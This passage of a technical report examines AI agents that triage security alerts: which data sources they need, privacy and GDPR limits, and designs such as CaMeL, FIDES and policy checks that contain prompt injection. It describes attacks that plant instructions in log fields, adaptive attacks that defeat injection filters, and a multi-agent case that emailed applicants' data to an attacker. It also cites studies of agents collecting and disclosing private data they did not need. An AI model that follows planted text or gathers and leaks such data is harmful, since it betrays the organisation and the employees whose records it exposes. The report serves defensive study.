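1. **List the decisions for each type of alert.** Dismissing an alert and disabling an account are separate decisions and may need different sources.
2. **List the questions that would change each decision.** For the Singapore login, one question is whether the accountant could be in Singapore. If nobody can name a question that a source would answer, leave the source out.
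3. **Find the source that an attacker can least easily alter.** The accountant enters her own trips, a travel agency confirms her flights, and the office doors record when she leaves. Someone with only her password would find the door record hardest to change. If it shows her leaving the Leeds office at 18:00, she can't be in Singapore by 02:40.
4. **Test the agent with that source and without it.** Use the same old alerts for both.
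5. **Drop sources that change nothing.** Remove one at a time and repeat the test, because two sources may answer the same question. Removing either one would then make no difference, but removing both could.

The source-removal test in step 4 needs alerts whose true outcome the team knows. Real attacks are rare, so the team will probably have to simulate some. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) replayed the network traffic of ten attacks into a working SOC's sensors, which produced 22 attack alerts for their study of SOC analysts, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*. The team should run the agent on each alert several times, because it may fetch different records each time.

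The team should compare total costs rather than count changed verdicts. A list of former employees may affect only one alert in a thousand, but that alert could come from an intruder using an old account. A source may also seem useless because the agent doesn't know how to query it. In Sola's benchmark, giving the agent table layouts reduced this problem.

Running the agent with no extra sources is also worthwhile. In the main sample Tsegai and colleagues used for ALERT-BENCH, two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 5 attack alerts and required no searches, while AIDA missed 7. The correct answers are needed to find this pattern, but a SOC with a few months of confirmed verdicts can check whether its own alerts follow a similar one.

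The team should repeat the test with false records, such as an invented trip for each simulated attack, because removing a source doesn't show what happens if an attacker falsifies it. Small samples can also be misleading. If none of 30 past attacks coincided with a recorded trip, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, which is close to the point where trusting trips is no longer worthwhile.

### Old, missing and unavailable records

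A record can also be wrong because it is out of date. If the accountant resigns at noon and the agent reads the previous night's copy of the HR data, she will still appear to be an employee. Data from each source needs a maximum age that fits how quickly the facts change. A day-old copy may be good enough for job titles, but too old for checking whether somebody still works there. The agent should receive the time of the last update with each record and treat anything older than the limit as unavailable.

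The right response to a missing record depends on what the record would have shown. A trip is a reason to dismiss an alert, so an agent that finds none should escalate, and a broken connection to the travel system only creates extra work for analysts. A suspicious request to reset the accountant's second login factor is a reason to escalate, so if the agent is reassured by finding no such request, a broken connection to the ticketing system could hide an attack. Agents in ALERT-BENCH made the same mistake when their searches returned nothing.

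A program should label failed searches, as AIDA's does, and the agent needs a verdict it can give when it can't settle a case. CORTEX has an "undetermined" category for alerts with insufficient evidence, but Wei and colleagues count these alerts among those that need no action. An undetermined alert should go to an analyst, at least when a missed attack would do a lot of damage.

### Analysts' reasons and changing criteria

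Asking analysts which sources they use is a sensible way to start the list, but it can't replace the test. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases each from the analysts' own SOC. The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. For one case about developers' network traffic, 11 analysts gave the right verdict, but only one could explain it.

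Several analysts said they lacked information, but nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or the company's asset database, which lists each device's role and owner. Connecting another system wouldn't have solved that problem. The study covered a single SOC and allowed about five minutes per case, so time pressure may have caused some of the poor explanations.

The sources a decision needs also change over time. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) had a language model learn triage instructions from analysts' past verdicts at a large company. For each of four alert types, the model learned from 100 alerts and then judged 150 later ones. On alerts about access to stored Windows credentials, its agreement with the analysts fell from 90.7% to 53.7%. It still caught every alert the analysts had escalated, so the whole decline came from false alarms.

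The company's software had changed, and almost 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that weren't in the earlier set, such as new security tools and employee applications. A current list of approved software might have resolved many of these alerts, although Chen and colleagues didn't test that. A source that changed few verdicts in spring could therefore be necessary by autumn.

The decline was more dangerous for alerts about suspicious programs, where the instructions caught every escalated alert in the earlier set but only 80.7% in the later one. Chen and colleagues suggest relearning the instructions from recent alerts whenever a spot check finds a wrongly dismissed attack or accuracy drops sharply. Either event would also be a good reason to repeat the source-removal test.

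Chen and colleagues' results measure agreement with the analysts, not whether the analysts were right, and analysts can disagree about the same alert. The researchers also assume that all tool results are accurate, so the study doesn't show whether the instructions would still work if a record were forged.

### Fetching sources in stages

Staged retrieval lets an agent avoid querying every necessary source for every alert. The agent first fetches a small fixed set of records, then queries other sources only if they could still change the verdict. For example, under the rule that requires both a trip and the usual laptop, the agent can check the laptop first. In 23% of the alerts, it finds an unfamiliar device and escalates without querying the travel system.

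In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the similar problem of how many tools an agent should acquire from a ranked list. They point out that too few tools leave the agent under-informed, while too many add cost, fill its context and expose private data. Their method of weighing each additional tool against its cost outperformed a simple score threshold in a retail test.

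Human analysts already work roughly this way. Kersten and colleagues watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations. The analysts took a median of 8 actions on alerts from successful attacks, twice as many as on other alerts. In 97% of investigations they looked at what the affected computer was doing, but they checked related alerts in only 48% and evidence about the attack in 58%.

Some of the analysts' shortcuts would be risky for an agent to copy. In 24 investigations, they cited a 404 response, which means that a web page doesn't exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. A 404 from a company server is fairly good evidence that an attack failed, but an attacker who runs the website can return a 404 while still recording any data in the request.

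Planted text could also convince the agent that an alert is harmless, so it never fetches the record that would expose the attack. An ordinary program should therefore enforce a minimum set of lookups before any alert is dismissed, whatever the model concludes.

The table applies this approach to four types of alert. It is a reasoned proposal, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| Alert | Needed at once | Only if doubt remains | Not needed |
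|---|---|---|---|
| Login from an unusual country | Device, second factor and recent sign-ins; what the account did next | Trip dates; recent reset requests; office door records | Reason for leave, salary, performance reviews |
| Suspected phishing email | Sender, wording and links; who received it and who clicked | Reputation of links and attachments; later sign-ins by people who clicked | Recipients' HR files and travel bookings |
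| Suspicious command on a computer | Full command; the program that started it; the user's permissions; the computer's role | Change tickets; software installation records; the same command on other computers | Leave records, travel bookings, email contents |
| Network scan from inside the company | Role and owner of the scanning machine; whether its connections succeeded | Change tickets; other alerts about the machine; who signed in to it | HR files, travel bookings, email contents |

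The first column has the most support. Chen and colleagues describe the sender, wording and links as the main evidence for phishing alerts, and the command and its parent programs as the main evidence for suspicious activity on a computer. CORTEX looks up the device when an alert involves a command, and earlier activity when it involves an unusual login. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts a case in which a scheduled security scan had set off network scan alerts. All 12 classified it correctly, and eight used the asset database and the scanner's identifier to explain it.

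Trip dates are in the second column because an intruder may be able to forge them and because travel and leave records are private. The last column has the least support, since none of these studies measured the effect of removing HR or travel data. There will also be exceptions. For example, if a phishing email mentions an employee's real holiday dates, the agent may need to find out who had access to them.

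## Which sources are sensitive, and how can an agent use them without seeing everything?

An agent may need a source that holds far more information than the decision requires. The travel dates in the accountant's HR file may explain the Singapore login, but the file might also show that she has cancer, that her manager gave her a written warning, and that the company plans to cut her job. An agent that opens the whole file to read two dates copies all of this.

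Rating individual fields therefore makes more sense than rating whole systems. For each field, a team can ask who would be harmed if the wrong person read it, and how badly. That person may be a thief or an analyst who sits near the accountant.

| System | Usually less sensitive | Most sensitive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR | Job title, office, whether the person still works there | Health details, reasons for leave, disciplinary records, planned dismissals | Colleagues learn about an illness, or hear about job cuts before HR announces them |
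| Ticketing | Ticket number, category, opening time | Pasted passwords and access keys, customers' data, whistleblowing reports | A thief uses a pasted key, or a manager finds out who reported him |
| Identity | Account name, department, last login | Recovery phone numbers, members of privileged groups, accounts without a second factor | An intruder picks the powerful account with the weakest protection |
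| Cloud | Region, type of resource | Stored secrets, network layout, firewall rules | An intruder gets a key, or a map of where to go next |

Planned dismissals are a hard case because a SOC has good reason to know about them. An employee who expects to lose their job may copy files before leaving. HR could ask the SOC to watch an account without saying why, although experienced analysts will probably guess the reason.

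### Harmless fields that become sensitive together

Suppose the accountant takes every third Thursday off, and on those days her phone checks her work email from a hospital's guest network. Anyone who sees both the leave calendar and the login record can guess that she is having treatment, even though neither contains health information.

Combining records can also help an intruder. A list of cloud administrators and a leave calendar show which administrators will be away next week and not watching their accounts. Without an agent, a person would need access to both systems and a reason to compare them. An agent can compare them in seconds during an unrelated investigation, so a team should also rate the sensitivity of the combinations of fields that one agent can reach.

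### What the Salesloft Drift thieves were looking for

The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift shows why ticket text is sensitive. Many companies had connected this chat product to Salesforce, where they kept their support cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.

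Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The attackers searched the data for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The researchers concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. Google told The Hacker News (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

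Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reports that the attackers studied its Salesforce system for several days, then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but it found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens but replaced them all. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the security company Zscaler also lost support-case text, along with business contact details.

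The stolen tokens gave the attackers access to the cases, so they didn't need to mislead a language model. A security agent's ticketing connection may have similar access. A company can reduce the damage by scanning tickets for secrets before an agent or a thief reads them. After the theft, Cloudflare built scanners that looked for known key formats and random-looking strings. A scanner like this would probably miss a simple password, and it couldn't recognise a whistleblower's report.

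### Where a copied record goes

If the agent fetches the accountant's reason for leave while it checks her dates, the text can end up in at least six other places:

- **The model provider.** Unless the company runs the model itself, the host sends the text to an outside provider, usually again with every later step. The contract and settings determine how long the provider keeps it.
- **The agent's memory.** If the product saves notes from past cases, the reason can reappear in an investigation of somebody else.
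- **The transcript.** An analyst who reviews the case can read the full result, even if the HR system would refuse to show it to him.
- **The audit log.** If the company sends its tool-call records to the SIEM, as the NSA recommends, the text may stay there for years.
- **The ticket.** The agent may mention the reason in its summary, which everyone with access to the ticket can read.
- **Other connected servers.** The model may include the reason in a later tool call.

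Deleting the original from the HR system doesn't delete any of these copies.

### How often agents collect and disclose too much

Experiments suggest that agents often collect more than they need, even without an attacker. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks with invented records from fields such as healthcare, finance and HR. The agents could complete every task without opening the private data that the researchers had marked as unnecessary. In some tasks, an agent could request either two laboratory results or the patient's entire record.

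The agents retrieved unnecessary private data in 6.8% to 52.0% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-5.1 and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more of this data, but GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and collected far less than either Claude model, so an agent doesn't have to collect a lot of unnecessary data to be useful.

After each task, Zhang and colleagues took away the agent's tools and asked it a question about the private information. The published rates imply that when an agent had collected this information, it disclosed some of it in 79% to 93% of cases. Of the seven kinds of over-collection, disclosure was most common (53% on average) when the agent could infer something sensitive from ordinary records, such as a pregnancy from a list of purchases.

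Privacy instructions reduced over-collection, but not enough. The rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confidentiality warnings inside the records were unreliable. Five agents disclosed more on tasks with warnings than on tasks without them, and three disclosed less, although the two sets of tasks were different. A SOC shouldn't expect an agent to avoid a file just because it's labelled confidential.

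These percentages don't show how often a security agent would over-collect in daily work, because the researchers designed each task to encourage a particular kind of over-collection. They also counted information as unnecessary if it was useful only for confirmation, which is too strict for an investigation where an attacker may have forged the first record.

Agents also share too much when they write to people. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to find information and send it to someone. Each task normally included four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't see, such as a colleague's pay or a draft contract.

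The nine models disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it passed on only 53% of the necessary information. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed a forbidden item in 27.8% of the tasks. When GPT-5 was warned to withhold sensitive information, that rate fell to 21.3%, but it passed on only 81% of the necessary information.

A SOC could make this worse by accident. When the user listed relevant sources for GPT-5 to consult, without filtering out sensitive ones, the share of tasks with a forbidden disclosure nearly doubled. An analyst who tells an agent to be thorough and check HR, tickets and email is doing much the same. These rates are approximate because Fu and colleagues used a language model to create the records and judge the disclosures, and its judgements matched people's in 83% to 91% of cases.

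Tool calls can leak data too. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three older models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a cancer hospital. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included unnecessary private data, such as the hospital's name when the weather service needed only the city. A security agent could make the same mistake by sending the accountant's name to a service that needs only a network address.

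Li and Xu also built a program that removes or generalises such details before a call leaves the agent. Across 307 calls, it cut their own measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92% without making the calls unusable. But its basic version recognised only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, so it works better as a backup to other protections.

### Seven ways to reveal less

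The safest approach is to keep unnecessary data from reaching the agent. The table shows how seven methods apply to the Singapore login.

| Method | What happens in the Singapore case | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | The HR server checks whether an approved trip covers Singapore on that date | Whether she was supposed to be there; HR's log also shows that the SOC is checking on her |
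| Field filtering | The agent gets her travel dates, destination and employment status, but not the rest of the file | The whole trip, and her travel habits if the agent asks often |
| Pseudonyms | Every system calls her "Employee 4821" | Everything else in the records, which may be enough to identify her |
| Case-limited access | The agent can read only her records, and only until the case closes | Every permitted field about her |
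| Separate servers by data class | One server holds travel dates, and the agent can't reach the one with medical and disciplinary records | Everything on the travel server; results from permitted servers still meet in the model's context |
| Local processing | A model on the company's own machines reads the HR text and passes on only the answer | The answer, plus the full text to anyone with access to those machines |
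| Short retention | A program deletes the raw results after 30 days | Everything until then, and any copies in tickets or with the provider |

A yes-or-no answer reveals the least, but only if the company limits the questions. An agent that can ask about any date could ask about every day of the year and rebuild the accountant's calendar. The server should therefore take the date and country from the alert and accept one question per alert. It also needs to be able to answer "unknown" when the travel system is down or out of date.

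Replacing employees' names with pseudonyms gives limited protection, because other details can still identify them. In a company of 2,000 people, 40 might be accountants and six of those might work in Leeds, but probably only one of them signed in from Singapore this week. Every system also has to use the same pseudonym for her, or the agent can't match her records. Replacing her name in the name fields is not enough either, because people also type it into ticket descriptions. Pseudonyms do make it harder to search a stolen transcript for a particular employee.

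Case-limited access stops an agent from browsing the files of people unrelated to an alert. However, an outsider may be able to trigger a case about someone by repeatedly failing to log in under that person's name. When a case opens, the agent should therefore have access to only the least sensitive fields.

The NSA recommends separate servers for tools with different classes of data. This separation limits what a thief can read with one stolen token. Processing the HR text locally keeps it away from the model provider, but the company then has to find a model that it can run itself and that is good enough, and small models differed widely in the ALERT-BENCH tests.

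For this alert, a reasonable default is a yes-or-no travel check that the agent can use only while the case is open. If doubts remain, an analyst with permission can look at the HR record without copying it into the agent's conversation. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that the workflow's owner set the limits with a privacy or subject expert, rather than leaving them to the agent. They didn't test such limits, and none of these experiments compared the seven methods in a working SOC.

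### Full audit logs or less personal data?

Short retention makes it harder to investigate the agent itself. The Cloudflare attackers deleted the record of their export job, and Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft only because other logs survived. The Salesloft intrusion had begun by June, but Cloudflare didn't learn of the theft until 23 August. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the early evidence by then.

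However, a log that keeps every tool result in full becomes another copy of the HR file, often with more readers than the original. The team can resolve much of this conflict by keeping two records. The long-term log would contain who started the investigation, which tools the agent called, which fields it requested and when, and what it decided. A restricted store would keep the full results for a shorter time, and the team could save the results of a suspicious case before they are deleted.

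Inputs to tool calls need the same care, because they can also contain private data. The long-term log can record that the agent searched for a particular staff number without copying the free text it sent. The drawback is that if the team discovers a year later that planted text misled the agent, the log will show which record the agent read but perhaps not what the record contained at the time.

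### What European law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, treats consulting personal data as processing, so the GDPR applies even if the agent doesn't save what it reads. The accountant works in Leeds, where the UK's version applies, but the main principles are the same.

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If HR collected travel dates to book flights and pay expenses, using them to check a login is a new purpose. The company then normally has to consider how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the employee, and what safeguards it has. A yes-or-no travel check would probably pass, but routine access to medical notes probably wouldn't. The company also has to tell employees about the new purpose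 before using the data for it.

The GDPR's data minimisation rule limits personal data to what the purpose requires, so an agent that requests a whole HR file to find two dates would be hard to defend. The GDPR also limits how long the company may keep data in a form that identifies people, but the company must be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules. This creates the same tension between deleting data and keeping evidence as an audit log does. An employee can also ask for a copy of her personal data, which could include what the agent's transcripts contain about her.

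Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including data about health, religion and trade union membership, unless an exception applies. Some exceptions cover employment-law obligations and legal claims, but there is no general exception for IT security. In most cases, the simplest solution is to block the agent from reading fields that contain such data.

In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, published an opinion on monitoring at work. It considered consent an unsuitable legal basis for most such monitoring, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. An employer can instead rely on a legitimate interest, such as protecting its systems, but the monitoring must be necessary, proportionate and as unintrusive as possible. The employer must also tell employees about it. The opinion isn't binding,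 and it mainly interprets the law that the GDPR replaced.

A company must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly if it uses new technology. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects. An agent that compares every employee's logins with HR records and can lock accounts might well qualify. If the assessment shows that high risks would remain, the company must consult the regulator before processing the data.

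EU countries can add their own employment rules by law or collective agreement, so an agent that is legal in one office may need changes in another. The GDPR may also change, as the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks these amendments in the text.

### How much access should the agent have?

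The security team's best argument for wide access is that nobody can know in advance which detail will expose an attack. Suppose the intruder used the accountant's password to add a false Singapore trip to the HR system at 02:10, half an hour before the login. If the agent asked whether the accountant was travelling, the HR server would return "yes", and only the time of the entry would reveal the forgery. There may be nobody in HR to ask at that hour. Employees also benefit from good security, since an intruder who reaches the payroll system can steal their bank details.

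The accountant can reply that she has probably done nothing wrong. In the previous section's invented example, 95% of the foreign logins were harmless, so an agent with wide access would open 19 innocent people's files for each attacked account. She also can't realistically refuse. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Opinion on Data Processing at Work* lists further risks of unrestricted monitoring, including that employees may stop communicating freely and find it harder to report illegal acts by colleagues or superiors. Without an agent, an analyst might have to phone HR and explain why he wants a file, which discourages him from looking out of curiosity. An agent can request files for every alert without anyone noticing.

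The agent should start with narrow access, because the accountant's argument is stronger for routine checks. The security team's argument is stronger for the few cases that remain suspicious, so an analyst should be able to widen access for one case by recording a reason. The team can then review which additional fields changed verdicts. If the time of a travel entry often exposes forgeries, the HR server can return "yes" only for trips entered at least a day before the login, without showing the agent the file.

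## Which designs limit the damage when planted text gets through?

A narrow HR query keeps private data away from an agent, but it doesn't keep out planted text. The agent still has to search the failed logins to judge the Singapore login, and an attacker can plant text in the usernames recorded there. A company can use filters or training to make the model less likely to follow such text. It can also design the system so that the attacker gains little even if the model does follow it. Only the second approach can offer guarantees, and it usually makes the agent less useful.

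### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, most of them against prompt injection. In most of the injection tests, a language model proposed variations of the planted text, a program scored them, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round.

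| Defence | Intended effect | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect planted instructions and block them | Above 90% |
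| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions and blocks them | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

The adaptive results are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. When attacking the filters, the attack program also had access to each filter's confidence score. An outsider who plants text in a failed login may never learn what the agent did with it, although he could practise on his own copy of a commercial product. In a competition held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the program succeeded in 69%.

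Filters can also block useful evidence. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task included harmless instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in first. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. It completed 10% with PIGuard and none with Protect AI's filter. PromptGuard2 didn't lower the completion rate, but attacks still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 38% without it. SOC records contain many harmless instructions, such as repair notes and helpdesk requests, so a team should measure what a filter removes from ordinary cases.

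Some filters cause less disruption. PromptArmor, for example, uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions. In a test reported in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), it cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%, and the agent still completed 90% of its tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had only 40 cases. A filter like this is worth having against careless attackers, but a SOC shouldn't give an agent more permissions because of it.

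### What a low failure rate means for a SOC

Recent models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark in which several agents share office, banking, chat and travel tasks. When each model faced 949 fixed attacks without any added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5.

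These rates don't apply to other attacks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool definitions, attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5.5 than against Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, and such refusals make an agent harder to misuse.

Developers also use public competitions, where attackers can adapt. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Gray Swan has run a series of them since late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants try to make frontier models leak or destroy data, compromise systems or send money.

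*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that some attacks succeeded against every frontier model in the competition. When a developer publishes a failure rate, a SOC should therefore check how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt their attacks and whether any filters were on.

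Even a rate too low to show up in a test can matter. With no successes in 949 cases, the true rate for GPT-5.5 on those attacks could still be about 0.4%. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 attacker-influenced records a day, 50 of which contain planted text, and each of those has an independent 0.4% chance of working:

- The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.004 = 0.2 a day, or one every five days.
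- The chance of at least one success in a day is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%.
- The chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.996^1,500, or about 99.8%.

The attempts are not independent. This estimate is too high if an attacker repeats text that always fails, and may be too low if he changes the wording after each failure. Failed logins take almost no effort, so the SOC should plan for the model to follow planted text sooner or later.

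### Separating the reader from the responder

One option is to divide the work between an investigating agent, which reads logs and tickets but has only read tools, and a responding agent, which can disable accounts but never sees those records. Text planted in the records then reaches an agent that can't carry out a response.

This protection depends on what the investigating agent passes to the responding agent. If it passes a written paragraph, that paragraph may include the attacker's instructions, as happened when Sentry's agent gave an attacker's fix to Cursor. The investigating agent should instead fill in fixed fields, such as a case number and a verdict from a short list. An ordinary program can then take the account name from the original alert.

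The investigating agent can still misuse its read tools, for example by opening HR files unrelated to the case. A tool-less reader, which is a separate model call that receives one record and one question, reduces this risk. It must answer in a fixed form, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a program rejects anything else. Planted text can make the reader choose the wrong answer, but none of these three answers can contain an instruction.

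In 2023, Simon Willison described a general version of this split, called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text without access to tools. CaMeL and FIDES both build on this pattern.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the evidence arrives

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It would handle the Singapore login as follows:

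1. The privileged model receives the analyst's request and the tool descriptions, but no records. It writes a short program that contains every tool call and every condition, such as "escalate if the device is unfamiliar".
2. An interpreter runs this program. It stores the results of each tool call in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
3. If the program needs to make sense of free text, the quarantined model reads the variable and returns the requested information.
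4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks this information against a security policy. For example, the policy can block an email that contains data the recipient isn't allowed to read.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the plan. Planted text in a username may affect which branch the program follows, but it can't add a request for the accountant's HR file, even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's instructions completely. The guarantee doesn't cover a poisoned tool definition, because CaMeL treats the analyst's request and the tool descriptions as trusted.

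In the MultiAgentDojo tests, running CaMeL separately on each agent cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In the small test in *The Devil is in the Context*, only 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed just 27.5% of the tasks.

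The loss in completed tasks is greatest when the agent's next step depends on what it finds. In AgentDyn, where every task works this way, CaMeL stopped all the attacks but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, it completed 67% of tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

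This is a serious limitation for a SOC, because CaMeL in effect has a model write a new enrichment script for each alert. CaMeL therefore suits routine alerts better than an open-ended search for an intruder.

A fixed plan can also hide mistakes. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the plan continued without catching the substitution. A SOC's plan should include a check that each result covers the right account and time.

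### Criticism of CaMeL and a fix for several agents

Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, point out that CaMeL doesn't check the agent's final output, so a summary could repeat planted instructions to an analyst, who might follow them. They add that using two models roughly doubles model calls, and that a company with hundreds of tools would have trouble maintaining a policy for each one. An attacker might also learn private information indirectly, for example from how often the agent contacts a website.

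Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found two further weaknesses in CaMeL. Its interpreter can fail to detect that a value depends on an untrusted condition, and its retries after a failure can leak information.

They also found a problem themselves when they connected three CaMeL agents: one that searched a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained planted instructions. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including those instructions, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker, even though each agent had kept to its own plan.

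The improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks any that contain tool results. No attack in MultiAgentDojo succeeded against it. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. A SOC that uses different agents to investigate and respond also needs to separate the instructions and data passed between them, whether or not it uses CaMeL.

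### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planning model can choose the next step after each result, but FIDES tracks which data has entered the model's context.

In FIDES, each piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything FIDES derives from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the source data may read the result. For example, if analysts A, B and C may read a log entry, and B, C and D may read a travel date, only B and C may read a summary of both.

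In the Singapore case, FIDES would work like this:

1. The SIEM returns a failed login. The time is trusted, but the attempted username is not.
2. FIDES stores the username in a variable. The planning model sees the time and the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask a tool-less model a question about it, or open it.
4. If the model opens it, everything the model produces from then on counts as untrusted.
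5. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels. It allows a consequential action, such as disabling an account, only if the decision came from trusted data. It allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

If FIDES's labels and policies are correct, text that the planning model has read from an untrusted source can't trigger a consequential action. FIDES also prevents the agent from sending private data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It doesn't prevent every indirect leak, because an observer might still infer something about the data from the order of the agent's tool calls.

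Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. However, they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A SOC doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and an attacker could exploit any field the SOC wrongly labels as trusted.

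The protection again made the agent less useful. By my arithmetic, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four test environments, compared with 50% for FIDES with policy checks. A simpler agent with the same kind of checks but no hidden variables completed 42%. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that used the variables more effectively.

FIDES can also apply looser rules to short answers. A yes-or-no answer contains only one bit of information, too little for an instruction, so a policy may let it influence a consequential action. This is reasonable for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request but risky for alert triage, where a single wrong "yes" to "Is this login harmless?" could close the alert. A SOC shouldn't dismiss an alert based on such an answer alone. Costa and colleagues didn't include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo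 tests.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues improved FIDES by telling the planning model about the policies, so that it opens fewer untrusted variables (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). Their agent, PRUDENTIA, can also ask a person to confirm that a record is trustworthy, rather than to approve each later action. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions overall. But if an analyst confirms a ticket without noticing the planted text, the attacker can influence every later step.

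### Policy checks, outgoing connections and sandboxes

A SOC can use parts of these designs without adopting a complete system. The most useful part is probably the policy check, an ordinary program that sits between the model and its tools. It considers the requested action, the user and the case, but ignores the model's explanation. For the Singapore alert, its rules might include:

- The agent may disable only the account named in the alert.
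- The agent may dismiss the alert only if the identity system recognises the device.
- After reading HR data, the agent may not write to anyone outside the security team during that case.

Rules like these need tools with narrow inputs. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL-style controls and Progent, which adjusts an agent's tool permissions as the agent works, on agents that used a command line. In nine of ten comparisons, the researchers couldn't distinguish the attack success rate with these controls from the rate without them. A likely reason is that one command-line tool can do almost anything, so it's hard to write a useful rule for it. The result applies only to the researchers' own adaptations of the two systems.

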